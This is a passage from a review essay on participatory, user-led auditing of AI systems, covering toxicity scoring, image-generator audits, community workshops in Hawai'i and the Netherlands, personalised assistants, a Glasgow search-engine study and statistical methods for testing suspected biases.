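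The disagreements point to an assumption behind Perspective's scores that one standard of toxicity suits everyone. This assumption becomes clear only when several people audit the same topic and want incompatible corrections, because a single user who disagrees with the scores may just have unusual taste. A developer can lower the score for a word, raise it or let each community choose, but no single setting will satisfy all of these users.

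### When the prediction misstates the user

IndieLabel never learns what the user thinks of most of the comments in its histogram. Suppose that r is the rating the user would give a comment, p is the rating that the model predicts and s is Perspective's score on the same scale. The tool compares the prediction with the score, but the user's audit concerns r − s. The two are related as follows:

p − s = (r − s) + (p − r)

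The first term on the right is the user's real disagreement with Perspective, and the second is the prediction error. When the two have opposite signs, the error can hide the disagreement. For example, a woman who considers a reclaimed slur harmless might rate a comment containing it 1 out of 5, while Perspective scores it 4, so the real disagreement is −3. But raters who agreed with her on the first 20 comments may have found the slur toxic, leading the model to predict that she would also rate the comment 4. The error is then +3 and the displayed difference is zero, so she and Perspective appear to agree on a comment that matters to her.

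The error can also create a false disagreement. If she agrees with Perspective that a comment deserves a 4 but the model predicts she would give it a 1, the histogram will highlight the comment. This mistake is less serious because she can read the comment and leave it out of her report, whereas she has no similar reason to open comments that seem to match.

Stanford HAI reports that the team found 20 ratings enough to train the model. That may well be true on average, but the predictions are likely to be worst for people whose views few raters share and for subjects the 20 comments did not cover. These are also the cases where a user audit could be most useful. As a simple precaution, the user could rate some randomly chosen comments from the topic before writing the report, including some on which the tool found agreement. Comparing these ratings with the predictions would help both the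 user and the developer judge how far to trust the other predictions.

The researchers contribute a lot, even though none of them has to sit beside the user. They chose the comments, the rating scale and the prediction method. The user sets a standard of judgment, chooses the topic and explains what Perspective got wrong.

### WeAudit: from a user's suspicion to a report

IndieLabel only works when there is a numerical score to compare with the user's rating, and generated images don't have one. WeAudit, the platform that Deng and colleagues built for auditing generative AI, instead has people compare images and discuss what they find. Their preliminary studies with eleven users and seven industry practitioners suggested that a tool for both groups had to prompt users to draw on their own experience and turn their observations into something developers could use.

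Auditing has four parts: comparing images, deliberating, reporting and verifying. Suppose, for example, that a user from Nairobi asks an image generator for pictures of "a successful business owner" and sees only people in suits in glass offices, although she knows successful business owners who work at market stalls.

She can recreate the grid that helped Google's users by putting the pictures next to a second set for "a successful business owner in Nairobi". If the market stalls appear only when she names the city, the first prompt probably defaults to a particular setting other than Nairobi. If both sets contain glass offices, the assumption may be about success or about business, and she needs another comparison to tell which.

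In deliberation, other users can tell her what they see in the same pictures. Someone may point out that all the business owners are young, which she had overlooked, or argue that an office is a reasonable default for a prompt with so little detail. The workshops run by DeVos and colleagues suggest such discussions also work well for finding missing information.

The report then has to contain enough for a stranger to understand the problem. A developer who read only "These pictures are biased" would have to guess what was wrong. A useful report would include both prompts and both sets of images, and explain that the pictures associate success with office work and whom this excludes. The developer is least likely to be able to supply that explanation.

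In verification, people who did not write the report check it. If they try the prompts and get similar pictures, the first result is less likely to have been an accident. Agreement from people who only read the report shows that the harm makes sense to them, but not how often the pictures occur. People who share an assumption may also all miss it.

Deng and colleagues evaluated the platform in a three-week study with users, then interviewed practitioners who work on generative AI. They report that the platform helped users notice and reflect on possible harms and describe them in ways practitioners could act on. The practitioners' favourable opinion matters because a report that nobody at a company can interpret is unlikely to change anything. However, the practitioners gave this opinion in interviews, where they did not have to find the cause of a problem or weigh it against other work.

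Researchers influence users through conversation in participatory prompting, but through the software in WeAudit. Nobody rewrites a WeAudit user's prompt, so its omissions remain visible. But the side-by-side display encourages people to look for problems that show up as differences between images, and the report form determines which details they write down. Because every user gets the same display and form, their effect is at least easier to study than that of a facilitator's remarks.

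### When an audit reveals an assumption

Some bad outputs reveal no assumption. Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based audits, where one output is enough to justify a correction, from comparison-based audits, which must show a pattern. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends "gorillas", nobody needed to know how often it happened, because it should never happen. Sweeney's arrest advertisement, by contrast, might have been a coincidence, so she had to compare many names commonly associated with Black people against other names.

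This distinction concerns how much evidence a complaint needs. Showing a hidden assumption nearly always requires comparing outputs, because an assumption is something that many outputs rely on. The examples below differ in how close they come to showing one.

| Finding | What users could establish | Assumption it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas" | One unacceptable output | None that the label alone can reveal |
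| An image-captioning system labelled mosques and synagogues "churches" | Related errors in everyday use | A religious building is a church |
| An image search for "engineers" returned mostly civil engineers | A pattern in one set of results | An engineer is a civil engineer |
| An image search for "wedding" returned mostly Western weddings | A pattern that different people noticed | A person searching for weddings wants Western ones |
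| Perspective gave high scores to reclaimed slurs | Repeated disagreement with particular users | A slur means the same whoever uses it |

The captioning error shows how comparing outputs can reveal a hidden assumption. Shen and colleagues recount that the product team spent many months looking for gender and racial biases, but learned about the religious buildings only after release. One mosque labelled "church" could be an ordinary mistake. When synagogues receive the same label, a reader can infer that the system seems to treat any place of worship as a church, and predict how it will caption a temple. A finding that allows such a prediction is more useful than a collection of bad outputs because others can test it.

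A pattern in a system's outputs counts as a misaligned assumption only once somebody explains whom it fails to fit. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, one participant thought that if all firefighters were white men, a search should return white men. Another in effect answered this kind of argument by pointing out that the statistics can themselves reflect discrimination. Both could accept the same count of faces in the results, but they disagreed about what an image search is for, and further testing of Google would not settle that.

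The Twitter case came close to revealing the cropping software's assumption that every picture has a single most important part, the one that attracts the eye. This assumption had little to do with skin colour. Madland had posted a picture of two people to compare what had happened to each of them, so any crop that kept only one defeated his purpose. Users who tested faces, ties and backgrounds learned a good deal about whom the software favoured, but they had less reason to question the assumption because their test pictures only made sense if the software had to choose one subject.

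An auditor who records only the input and the output will miss what the user was trying to do and what they thought of the result. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system through which communities evaluate LLMs using records of their members' ordinary conversations, treats both as essential data. When someone reports an odd image or chatbot reply, a line saying what they were trying to do may turn the report into evidence of an assumption that did not fit.

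## How are the methods adapted to particular communities and to personalised systems?

Some assumptions look wrong only to people who know a place, a culture or an age group well, so researchers have adapted audits and workshops to particular communities. Personalised systems fit their replies to what they have stored or inferred about each user, so the members of a group may have no common output to examine.

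### Teachers in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i have been required to include Hawaiian culture and language in their lessons since 1987, and they are adopting AI quickly. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on O'ahu. Fifteen of the educators had used AI in their teaching. Half of the group reported encountering bias when using AI for educational purposes.

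Participants first described how they used AI and what worried them. The facilitators then showed them real outputs from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini: a maths problem for fifth graders in Honolulu, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a modern Hawaiian classroom and of an 'ohe kāpala, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. After a short presentation on auditing, participants designed tools to help them find problems in such outputs. Two groups sketched as many ideas as they could in about ten minutes, and the other two developed some of those ideas into storyboards, series of drawings that show a tool in use.

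In the maths problem, three friends go pineapple picking. Malia picks 4 more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. Anyone who does the sum can find an error, because Kai would have to pick 4.8 pineapples. It takes local knowledge, however, to object to the pineapples, which the output presents as a natural detail of life in Hawai'i. Participants said that pineapples did not represent them and that people could find the example offensive, since the fruit is associated with the islands' colonisation. They would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as taro.

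The researchers chose this example because they considered it stereotypical and offensive, so the discussion doesn't show that the teachers would have picked it out on their own. Better evidence comes from participants who said they often saw pineapples in AI outputs. Some members of another group saw no bias in the problem.

The objection to the classroom pictures was less predictable. Participants noticed that all the children looked Polynesian, which a researcher worried about the erasure of Native Hawaiians might have approved of. One participant pointed out that perhaps 30% of the pupils at their school were white. Others thought the room looked like one from the 1980s. The pictures seemed to reflect assumptions that everyone in Hawai'i is of Hawaiian descent and that Hawaiian life belongs to the past.

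People living in Hawai'i did not always notice a problem. When the facilitators showed a misleading picture of an 'ohe kāpala, participants in one workshop said they had never heard of the object. In another, a Native Hawaiian participant rejected the picture and warned that teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use it without questioning it. If the researchers had recruited only from the first group, they might have concluded that the picture was harmless.

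The most distinctive tool participants proposed would trace the genealogy of a source. A Hawaiian proverb or traditional story can have several legitimate interpretations, so a teacher can't check an AI's version against a single correct one. Participants wanted to know who had written the source and also who had taught that person, which an ordinary citation doesn't show.

They also wanted to see which perspectives an answer included and which it left out. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of missing perspectives is potentially infinite. A tool could let the user name a perspective and then check for it, but this would not help with perspectives the user never thought of.

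A third proposal was a way to flag doubtful outputs, which pupils could use too. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension. A teacher who was unsure about a picture of a stamp could look up earlier reports or pass the picture to a more experienced member of the community. The design is still a proposal, so its value to a newcomer is unproven. The researchers first planned a general auditing tool for educators across Hawai'i, but dropped the idea because cultural knowledge depends heavily on local relationships and trust.

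### Teenagers as auditors

Teenagers know things about their own generation that adults don't, but they may need help turning this knowledge into a test. For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) invited 17 people aged 13 to 17 to a two-hour workshop. Most were girls with some experience of computing.

The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google Images and Google's search suggestions by getting an output they thought was wrong or harmful, or disagreed with. They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI and tried again. Finally, they used a tool that displayed the images from two prompts side by side, with a form for recording how harmful the result was, whom it could harm and how to improve it.

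Many prompts came from the participants' own interests. A girl who crocheted saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks found that a picture showed the wrong species. A third tried "brain rot" because she thought only people her age used the term. The errors in the stitches and the shark were factual, and an adult with the same interest could have caught them.

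The girl who had tried "brain rot" later found something closer to a hidden assumption when she compared images for "African American person in the neighborhood" and "White American person in the neighborhood". She objected that children would grow up thinking some groups have better houses than others. The images apparently reflected an assumption that a person's race indicates what kind of house they live in. She explained the harm from the position of someone still growing up, though an adult could also have seen the difference in the houses.

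She had needed a lot of support to get there. In the first round she had tested for misinformation about COVID and stolen elections, and even after the lesson she did not try any prompts about social bias. She tried them only with the comparison tool and the examples that introduced it.

Across the whole group, the share of prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11.4% before the lesson to 48.4% after it. Solyst and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had begun to see AI as part of society as well as a technical system. But the lesson had included biased pictures of weddings and secretaries, so the teenagers may just have followed its examples. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the two explanations. Prompts about teenage trends fell from 10.5% to 7.8%. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that support like this lesson can narrow what young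 people look for, which would waste the knowledge teenagers have that adults most lack.

The tool also relies on users to choose a fair comparison. One participant compared "girls playing sports" with "guys playing sports". The first prompt produced young girls playing alone, and the second mostly muscular, shirtless men playing together. The researchers agreed that the result was biased. But "girls" can mean children, whereas "guys" usually means young men, so the wording may explain the difference in age, though not why the girls were alone. Comparing "girls" with "boys" would have been a better test, and a facilitator could have suggested it.

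### Life stories before any AI

The teachers and teenagers started from AI outputs. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) argues that work with minoritised communities should start earlier, before anyone has proposed a system. By the time people join a design project, its organisers have usually decided what the problem is and what would count as success. Participants can then suggest improvements, but they have little chance to object that the system solves the wrong problem.

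The researchers tried this approach with 13 women and non-binary people of colour who relied on Dutch healthcare. The participants formed two groups, each of which met weekly for four weeks at a community centre in their neighbourhood. In the first session, the facilitator asked each person to describe all the healthcare events and experiences that had been important to them. The question follows an interview method that lets people decide which events to include.

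One participant described taking a restless, crying child to a doctor, who told her she could not turn up without an appointment. She went to another doctor, and the child spent two weeks in hospital with a lung virus. In the second session, the participants turned experiences like this into rules for healthcare, including rules about listening to patients and taking them seriously.

AI came up only in the third session. The facilitator asked whether it should have any role in responding to these experiences and, if so, where and how. Participants could answer that it should have none. They then discussed a real case, an application being developed to calculate heart disease risk.

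This order keeps participants from defining the problem around the application. If the sessions had opened with the application, participants would probably have discussed whether its scores were accurate or easy to understand, and everyone would have assumed that patients mainly lacked a good estimate of their risk. Instead, one participant recalled that her healthcare provider had not completely understood her, and asked how AI would do any better. The participants had also written their rules before they saw any AI, so they could judge a proposal by a standard it had not influenced.

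This approach is difficult in practice because people find it hard to discuss a technology they know little about. Participants said so, and the facilitator introduced the heart disease application partly for that reason. The researchers ran no comparison sessions that began with the technology, and they selected quotations to illustrate their approach, so the claim about what it prevents is supported mainly by argument.

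The four sessions were preparation for joint examination, because they did not examine any AI outputs. Other facilitators could easily use the same order, for example by asking the market trader in Nairobi how she got through last month before showing her the budget.

### When each user gets a different answer

Users of a personalised assistant may receive different outputs for the same task, so they cannot discuss "the output" as if there were only one. Suppose two market traders ask the same assistant for a family budget. One told it months ago that she lives with her mother, and the other has never mentioned her household. If only the second trader's budget has a line for a partner's contribution, the difference may come from the assistant's memory, the traders' wording or chance.

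Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that audits of such systems should examine what happens between a particular user and the system over time, including how the user interprets it. Cha, who also worked on the Hawai'i study, objects to three assumptions that many audits make: that auditors can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time.

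Cha's discussion of real use relies on *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compares field tests with offline tests, where a model receives each question with no memory of the user. Field results were consistently more varied than offline results. They were also more varied than the results for every kind of simulated user except "Profile". This exception weakens the case for relying only on real interactions, since some simulations may reproduce much of the variety. The study itself recommends simulating personalisation in tests.

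But a simulation only supplies outputs, and somebody still has to judge whether they suit the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI systems that write personalised research reports, tested whether four LLMs could predict if real users had been satisfied with particular outputs. For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right about two times in three. None of the four did significantly better than that. The researchers used the models off the shelf and allow that extensive engineering might improve the predictions, but for now the result is a good reason to ask the users.

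Cha's objection to treating groups as uniform also applies to the systems themselves. She cites an experiment by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. The recommendations are based on the assumption that a person's name indicates their taste in films. Some users will like the recommendation and others won't, so an audit that reports one verdict for the whole group will misrepresent some of them.

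A user's judgment can change too. Cha gives the hypothetical example of someone who at first enjoys recommendations for food from their culture but later finds them reductive. A single workshop would record only one of these judgments. Cha also cites psychological research in which people's circumstances affected whether they saw an ambiguous remark as harmful.

Cha argues that relying on better personalisation to solve the problem, with the system eventually learning what bothers each user, would burden some users much more than others. People who fit the system's defaults need to do very little. The market trader would have to keep correcting her budget, and to get a good one she would have to reveal that her income is irregular and that no partner shares the costs. The system might then stereotype her as a struggling single mother instead.

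Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful or misaligned during the conversation and explain why if they wish. They could also see descriptions that other users had written, then adopt, change or reject them. The members of a group would still get different outputs, but they could discuss the same descriptions, none of which would count as the correct one.

This position paper has no new experiment, and its evidence is stronger on the variation between outputs than on the benefits of the proposed remedy. Cha also limits the argument to harms that users notice and experience as negative. For example, a trader who thinks her budget is fine would have no reason to mark it.

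A group could make comparison easier by having each member send the same request twice, once from their usual account and once with memory and personal settings switched off. The second set of replies would be close to a common output, though members would need to send both versions several times.

### Collecting conversations with their purposes

*MonitrLLM* takes a different approach to the lack of a common output by having users answer the same questions about different conversations. It is a browser extension that runs beside ChatGPT. To report a conversation, the user fills in a form with five fields: a description of the interaction, its purpose, how it went, a link for accessing the conversation outside ChatGPT, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The system then retrieves the full transcript and stores it with the answers.

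The researchers tried it for two weeks with 26 students at one American university. They asked the students to use ChatGPT as usual and report conversations, good or bad, that seemed worth reflecting on. This produced 194 usable reports. Two researchers read each student's purpose and account of the outcome before reading the transcript, and they counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one.

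The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations contained a failure. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and called the replies helpful, but said they were inaccurate about 10% of the time. Someone who saw only the rating would have counted the conversation as a success, and the transcript also looked productive.

Of the 45 failures, 15 were misinterpretations, in which ChatGPT answered a different question or framed the task unhelpfully. This category is the closest to misaligned assumptions. One student pasted in a passage for grammatical analysis, with quotation marks and bracketed dots for missing words, and was frustrated that ChatGPT did not treat it as a quotation. As in the misalignment diaries, the stated purpose makes such a case easier to interpret.

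Another 11 failures had no clear cause. One student found some brainstorming "really generic", but thought this was inevitable and even preferable, since ChatGPT didn't know much about them. A developer who saw only the complaint might have added more personalisation, which this student did not want.

The failure rate covers only the conversations that students chose to report, not all their use of ChatGPT. The form also has no field for what the chatbot had already stored about the user. This matters for personalised systems, because if two students got different answers to the same question, their transcripts might not show why. Communities can change the form, and a field for memory and personal settings would be useful. The researchers wrote all the questions and categories for the pilot themselves, but they recommend that future communities help decide what to measure.

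### Privacy, workload and narrow findings

Real conversations contain details of people's lives, so *MonitrLLM* collects only the conversations that users submit, identifies each user by a random code, and lets users view or delete their reports. The researchers also told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations.

That instruction protected the students but probably excluded some of the most useful evidence, because people are most likely to meet assumptions about income, illness or family when they ask about those subjects. The random code offers limited protection if a transcript contains a CV or describes a medical problem, especially when all the contributors attend the same university. Conversations can also describe people who have not agreed to take part, such as the market trader's mother. A group could share only the relevant lines and change the identifying details,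 but this might leave out the earlier message that explains the reply.

Someone who deletes a report may still have to deactivate the link to the conversation. If they deactivate the link first, the researchers may lose the evidence. In the pilot, the researchers had to exclude 12 reports because the transcripts were no longer available.

A community may have knowledge to protect as well as personal data. Teachers in the Hawaiian-language programme feared that people would criticise or misuse their materials if they put them online, but a tool that traces sources would need this kind of material. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the community to store the data locally and share it only with people it trusts. The groups in the different workshops disagreed about who should be in charge. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred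 to leave it to each school.

Young auditors need further protection because they may come across disturbing outputs. Solyst and colleagues obtained consent from parents, told participants not to enter personal information and did not record the whole session. Even so, disgust was one of the emotions participants reported most often when they used the comparison tool. The earlier rounds, in which they explored freely and talked with friends, were more playful.

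In a small community, a few people may end up doing most of the work. The design for Hawai'i sends uncertain cases to experienced members, so their workload would grow as more newcomers used the tool. Somebody would also have to maintain the collection of sources. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers begin with simpler tasks, such as checking facts, and take on questions of interpretation as they learn. Cha's shared descriptions could save people from explaining the same problem repeatedly, though the most confident members might define it for everyone else.

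Thorough methods also take time. Each participant in the Dutch study attended four sessions of three to four hours. The organisers provided food and made sure the payments did not reduce anyone's state benefits. The teachers in Hawai'i gave up only an hour after school, which had to cover two presentations, a discussion of real outputs and a design exercise.

The findings may apply only to the people who took part. Zhao and colleagues warn that teachers on other islands, in private schools or with older pupils could have different concerns, and that their volunteers may have been unusually willing to use AI. The teenagers came largely from science and technology programmes, so they can't represent their generation either. Other communities can more safely reuse the question behind the objection to pineapples in the Hawai'i study, which is whether a local detail comes from residents' lives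 or from outsiders' idea of the place. Replacing every pineapple with taro would not address that question. A teacher in Nairobi could ask it of a maths problem about lions, and her colleagues might well disagree about the answer.

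## What do users miss, and how can a finding be checked?

Users can report only the assumptions they notice, and most studies have no record of the ones users overlook. Researchers at the University of Glasgow addressed this by planting a misleading search result and observing whether people auditing the system questioned it.

### The Glasgow search audit

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes a participatory audit, a facilitated session in which people judge a system against standards they set themselves. The researchers held three two-and-a-half-hour workshops in late 2025, with 21 people in total from around the university. Participants needed no knowledge of AI. Seventeen were under 35, and many were students.

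The facilitators first had participants practice auditing. Each group checked TikTok's explanation of its recommendations against the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain them in plain language. The group then looked at a Wikipedia search for "chemist", a word that can mean a scientist or a pharmacy, and discussed the lack of gender and ethnic diversity in the biographies it returned. Next, participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came up most often, followed by freedom from bias, accuracy and user control. These became the standards for the audit.

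Participants then did four tasks with a search engine the researchers had built for a copy of English Wikipedia. It used two rankers, which are programs that order the results. A keyword ranker called BM25 finds pages containing the search words. A neural ranker called MonoT5 then reorders the first 100 of those pages by how well their meaning fits the search.

| Task | Search | What participants used | How they reacted |
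|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "famous doctor" | The keyword ranker | They found it too literal |
| 2 | "famous doctor" | The neural ranker | They found it more suitable but noticed who was missing |
| 3 | "famous doctor" | Both rankers, with details about each page, filters and a button for balancing the results | They recognised patterns of bias but felt that filtering came too late to fix them |
| 4 | "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller | The neural ranker, with one planted result in the top five | They accepted the list until facilitators pressed them |

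The second task shows what users can add to an expert's measurements. One of the researchers judged the relevance of the results for "famous doctor" and calculated a standard score from 0 to 1, which is higher when relevant pages are nearer the top. The keyword ranker scored 0.09 and the neural ranker scored 1. But one participant wrote of the neural ranker's list, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." Another asked how the system measured fame. The list seemed to reflect an assumption that a famous doctor is a European man from the past, which the relevance score did not measure.

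But participants may have raised gender and ethnicity only because the facilitators had just used the "chemist" practice search to draw attention to them. The study can't show that people would have raised these subjects without help.

For the fourth task, the researchers altered the entry for one person's biography, which normally ranked 17th, so that the neural ranker placed it in the top five. Participants had instructions to read all five snippets carefully, but they accepted the list at first, and one note called the results "quite relevant". They raised doubts only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely at individual results. One participant then thought the biography's snippet read strangely, and another suspected a publicity stunt. The researchers explained the deception at the end of the task.

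In the last exercise, participants connected features of search engines with their possible consequences. Rezk and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds of impact:

- Epistemic impacts affect what people believe, and include misinformation, misplaced trust and the effort of checking whether a source is credible.
- Representational impacts concern who appears in the results, such as the absence of minority perspectives.
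- Infrastructural impacts come from how search is built and controlled. Participants mentioned unknown sources, manipulation, the lack of any way to contest a result, and the power of a few companies.
- Downstream social impacts include political polarisation and the reinforcement of stereotypes.

This is a broad list for a short workshop, and many of the items would not show up in a relevance score. But it records what participants feared or had experienced, and the study did not measure whether the search engine had any of these effects. The researchers also influenced some of the items, because participants had just learned about the planted result and the facilitators introduced the exercise with an example about manipulated rankings.

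### What the planted result shows about trust

Rezk and colleagues argue that participants came to trust the neural ranker because it did well in the earlier tasks, and that this trust made them less critical. Some of the evidence supports this. Participants who had complained about the keyword ranker's literal results raised few doubts about the neural ranker's method, even when they objected to the people it left out. One participant said of AI output that "we take it as truth".

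But everyone did the tasks in the same order, and nobody saw the planted result under different conditions. Participants had been auditing for over an hour by the fourth task and may have been tired. The researchers had chosen the search, and Tylenol is an American brand that people in Glasgow may not know well. One comment suggests that the snippet mentioned brands the person had advertised, so the biography may have been relevant to the search. Any of these could explain why participants did not object, even if trust had not made them less critical.

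A comparison group could have helped separate the explanations. Half the participants could have seen the same five results labelled as a keyword search. If the number who questioned the biography had differed between the two halves, that would have been evidence that the ranker's reputation mattered. Starting some groups with the fourth task would have tested the effect of the earlier tasks. The study also doesn't report how many of the 21 people noticed the problem unprompted, and someone who noticed may have kept quiet in the group.

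The study shows that people can miss a misleading result even when they know they are conducting an audit and have been told to read carefully. Treating users' silence as approval is therefore risky in any session. A hidden assumption may be even easier to miss than the planted biography, because it needn't involve strange wording.

### The chance of catching an assumption

Each ranker always returned the same results for the same search, so everybody in Glasgow was shown the planted biography. An LLM's replies vary, so a user can catch an assumption only if they receive a reply that contains it and then notice it.

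Suppose that an assumption appears in 10% of replies. The chance that a single reply does not contain it is 0.9, and the chance that six replies in a row do not contain it is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

Now suppose that users notice the assumption 30% of the time when it appears. The chance of catching it in any one reply is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the chance of catching it at least once in six replies is:

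1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 17%

A participatory prompting session often has about six turns, so users would miss this assumption in five out of six sessions. More generally, if an assumption appears in a share p of replies and users notice it with probability q, they will catch it at least once in n replies with probability 1 − (1 − pq)^n. The values in the table are invented, but they show how much the chance of catching an assumption depends on how readily users notice it.

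| Share of replies with the assumption | Chance that a user notices it | Chance of catching it in six replies | Replies needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 47% | 16 |
| 10% | 30% | 17% | 53 |
| 50% | 30% | 62% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 14% | 64 |

The assumption in the last row is very common, but hardly anyone finds it odd. Users are slightly less likely to catch it than the one in the second row, which is only a fifth as common. Many of the most common assumptions may be like this, since people rarely question assumptions they share.

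These calculations treat the replies as independent of one another, and each chance to notice an assumption as independent too, but neither is quite true. Earlier messages in a conversation influence later replies, and even in separate conversations, an assumption may depend on the wording of the request. If it appears in every reply to one prompt in ten and never in replies to the others, then sending one randomly chosen prompt six times gives a 10% chance of seeing it, the same as sending it once.

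Whether someone notices an assumption probably depends even more on the person. Suppose the 30% figure means that three people in ten always recognise the assumption, because of something in their own lives, and the other seven never do. One person who reads six replies then has a 14% chance of catching it, and reading more replies can't raise that chance above 30%. If ten people each read six replies, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them catches it. Researchers with a fixed number of replies should therefore usually spread them across people with different experience.

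### Are five users enough?

Usability researchers have argued about the same arithmetic for decades. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 evaluations of computer interfaces. Five were tests with users, and in the other six, evaluators inspected the interface themselves. They found that this formula described the results well:

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

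Here, i is the number of users or evaluators, N is the total number of problems in the interface, and λ is the probability that one person's session reveals an average problem. Across the studies, λ averaged 0.31. With that value, five people would find 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems. Many practitioners came to assume that five users were enough for any usability test.

Nielsen and Landauer also divided detection in a user test into two steps. The user has to run into the problem, and the experimenter has to notice it. The second step can easily fail when the experimenter watches in silence. Joint examination makes this less likely, because the user and the researcher discuss what has just appeared and either can point out a problem.

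λ averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 in the individual studies. At 0.12, five users would find only 47% of the problems. That value came from a test of an office software package in which 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which only one user encountered. Testing more users would probably have revealed more problems.

The results also depend on which five people are tested. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A team that tests only five users can't tell whether they found nearly all of the problems or only about half.

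Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, object that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how individuals differ. The formula correctly predicted the number of problems found in their own data, but that number alone could have been highly misleading about how frequent and severe the problems were. Nielsen (2000) also limits the formula to comparable users who will use a website in fairly similar ways, and recommends testing more people when a site has several distinct groups.

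This condition rarely holds for hidden assumptions, since researchers involve users because their circumstances differ. Five bank clerks could approve a family budget that would be useless to a market trader, and adding a sixth clerk would do little to reveal the problem.

The total N is also a problem, because nobody can list everything that an LLM's replies take for granted. An interface has a limited number of screens and functions, so it makes some sense to estimate how many faults are left, but a claim to have found 84% of the assumptions in an LLM's replies would be meaningless. The formula is more useful for planning a search for one particular assumption, and for interpreting a search that finds nothing. If a researcher checks 100 independent replies and the assumption never appears, it could still be present in about 3% of replies, because at that rate about one such search in twenty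 would find no examples.

### Testing a complaint with matched prompts

Users can also report a pattern that isn't there after getting two or three odd replies by chance. DeVos and colleagues found that some people keep believing in a bias even after a search turns up little evidence for it. A matched-prompt test can check such a belief by repeatedly running two prompts that differ in only one detail.

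Take an invented example. A retired network engineer asks an assistant how to move her photos to a new phone and mentions that she is 68. The reply explains what "the cloud" is. She suspects that the assistant assumes older people know little about technology. A researcher could test this as follows:

1. Write two prompts that are identical except that one says "I'm 68" and the other says "I'm 38".
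2. Decide what to count before looking at any replies. Here, a reply counts if it explains at least one basic technical term.
3. Run each prompt 100 times, always in a new conversation with memory switched off. Alternate between the prompts, so that any change to the product during the test affects both.
4. Remove any mention of age from the replies, shuffle them, and have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which reply do the counting.

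Suppose that 62 of the 100 replies to the 68-year-old explain a basic term, compared with 41 of the 100 replies to the 38-year-old. The difference is 21 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give a somewhat different result, and the standard error estimates how much such results vary by chance:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.069

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, so it runs from about 7 to 35 points. Across many tests, intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference about 95% of the time. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that mentioning the higher age makes an explanation more likely. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, which could be slight or very large.

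Ten runs of each prompt would have been too few to establish a difference. Counts of six and four give a difference of 20 points, almost the same as before, but the interval runs from about −23 to 63. The assistant might explain more to the older user, more to the younger one, or the same to both. A user who compares a handful of replies by hand can't tell which is true either, even if the difference looks obvious to her.

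### Testing many suspicions at once

A workshop may produce dozens of complaints, and testing them all creates another source of false findings. If a group tests 30 suspicions that are all mistaken and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, there is a 79% chance that at least one will appear confirmed.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 30 suspicions, the new threshold is about 0.17%. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the phone example about 0.3% of the time. That result would be convincing if the engineer's complaint were the only one the researchers tested, but it would narrowly miss the threshold if the complaint were one of 30. The researchers could then run the two prompts again and judge the complaint on the new replies alone.

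In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of testing. They had seven models decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students to university. For each task, another LLM read 30 of the applications and suggested details that might affect a decision. The system then produced two versions of each application it tested, one emphasising a suggested detail and one without it, and compared the models' decisions.

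Most pairs of applications, one with a given detail and one without it, receive the same decision and so give no evidence that the detail has an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs with different decisions. If chance alone explained the differences, about half of these pairs should favour the version with the detail. A clear imbalance suggests that the detail matters. The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction to allow for the number of details they tested.

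In one test, researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. No applicant could detect a difference this small from their own case, and the test with 100 runs of each prompt would almost certainly miss it too. In the hiring task, the detected gender and race effects favoured women and applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against these groups would have missed them.

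Some of the findings may still be wrong, because about a third of the detected biases have 95% intervals that include zero. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

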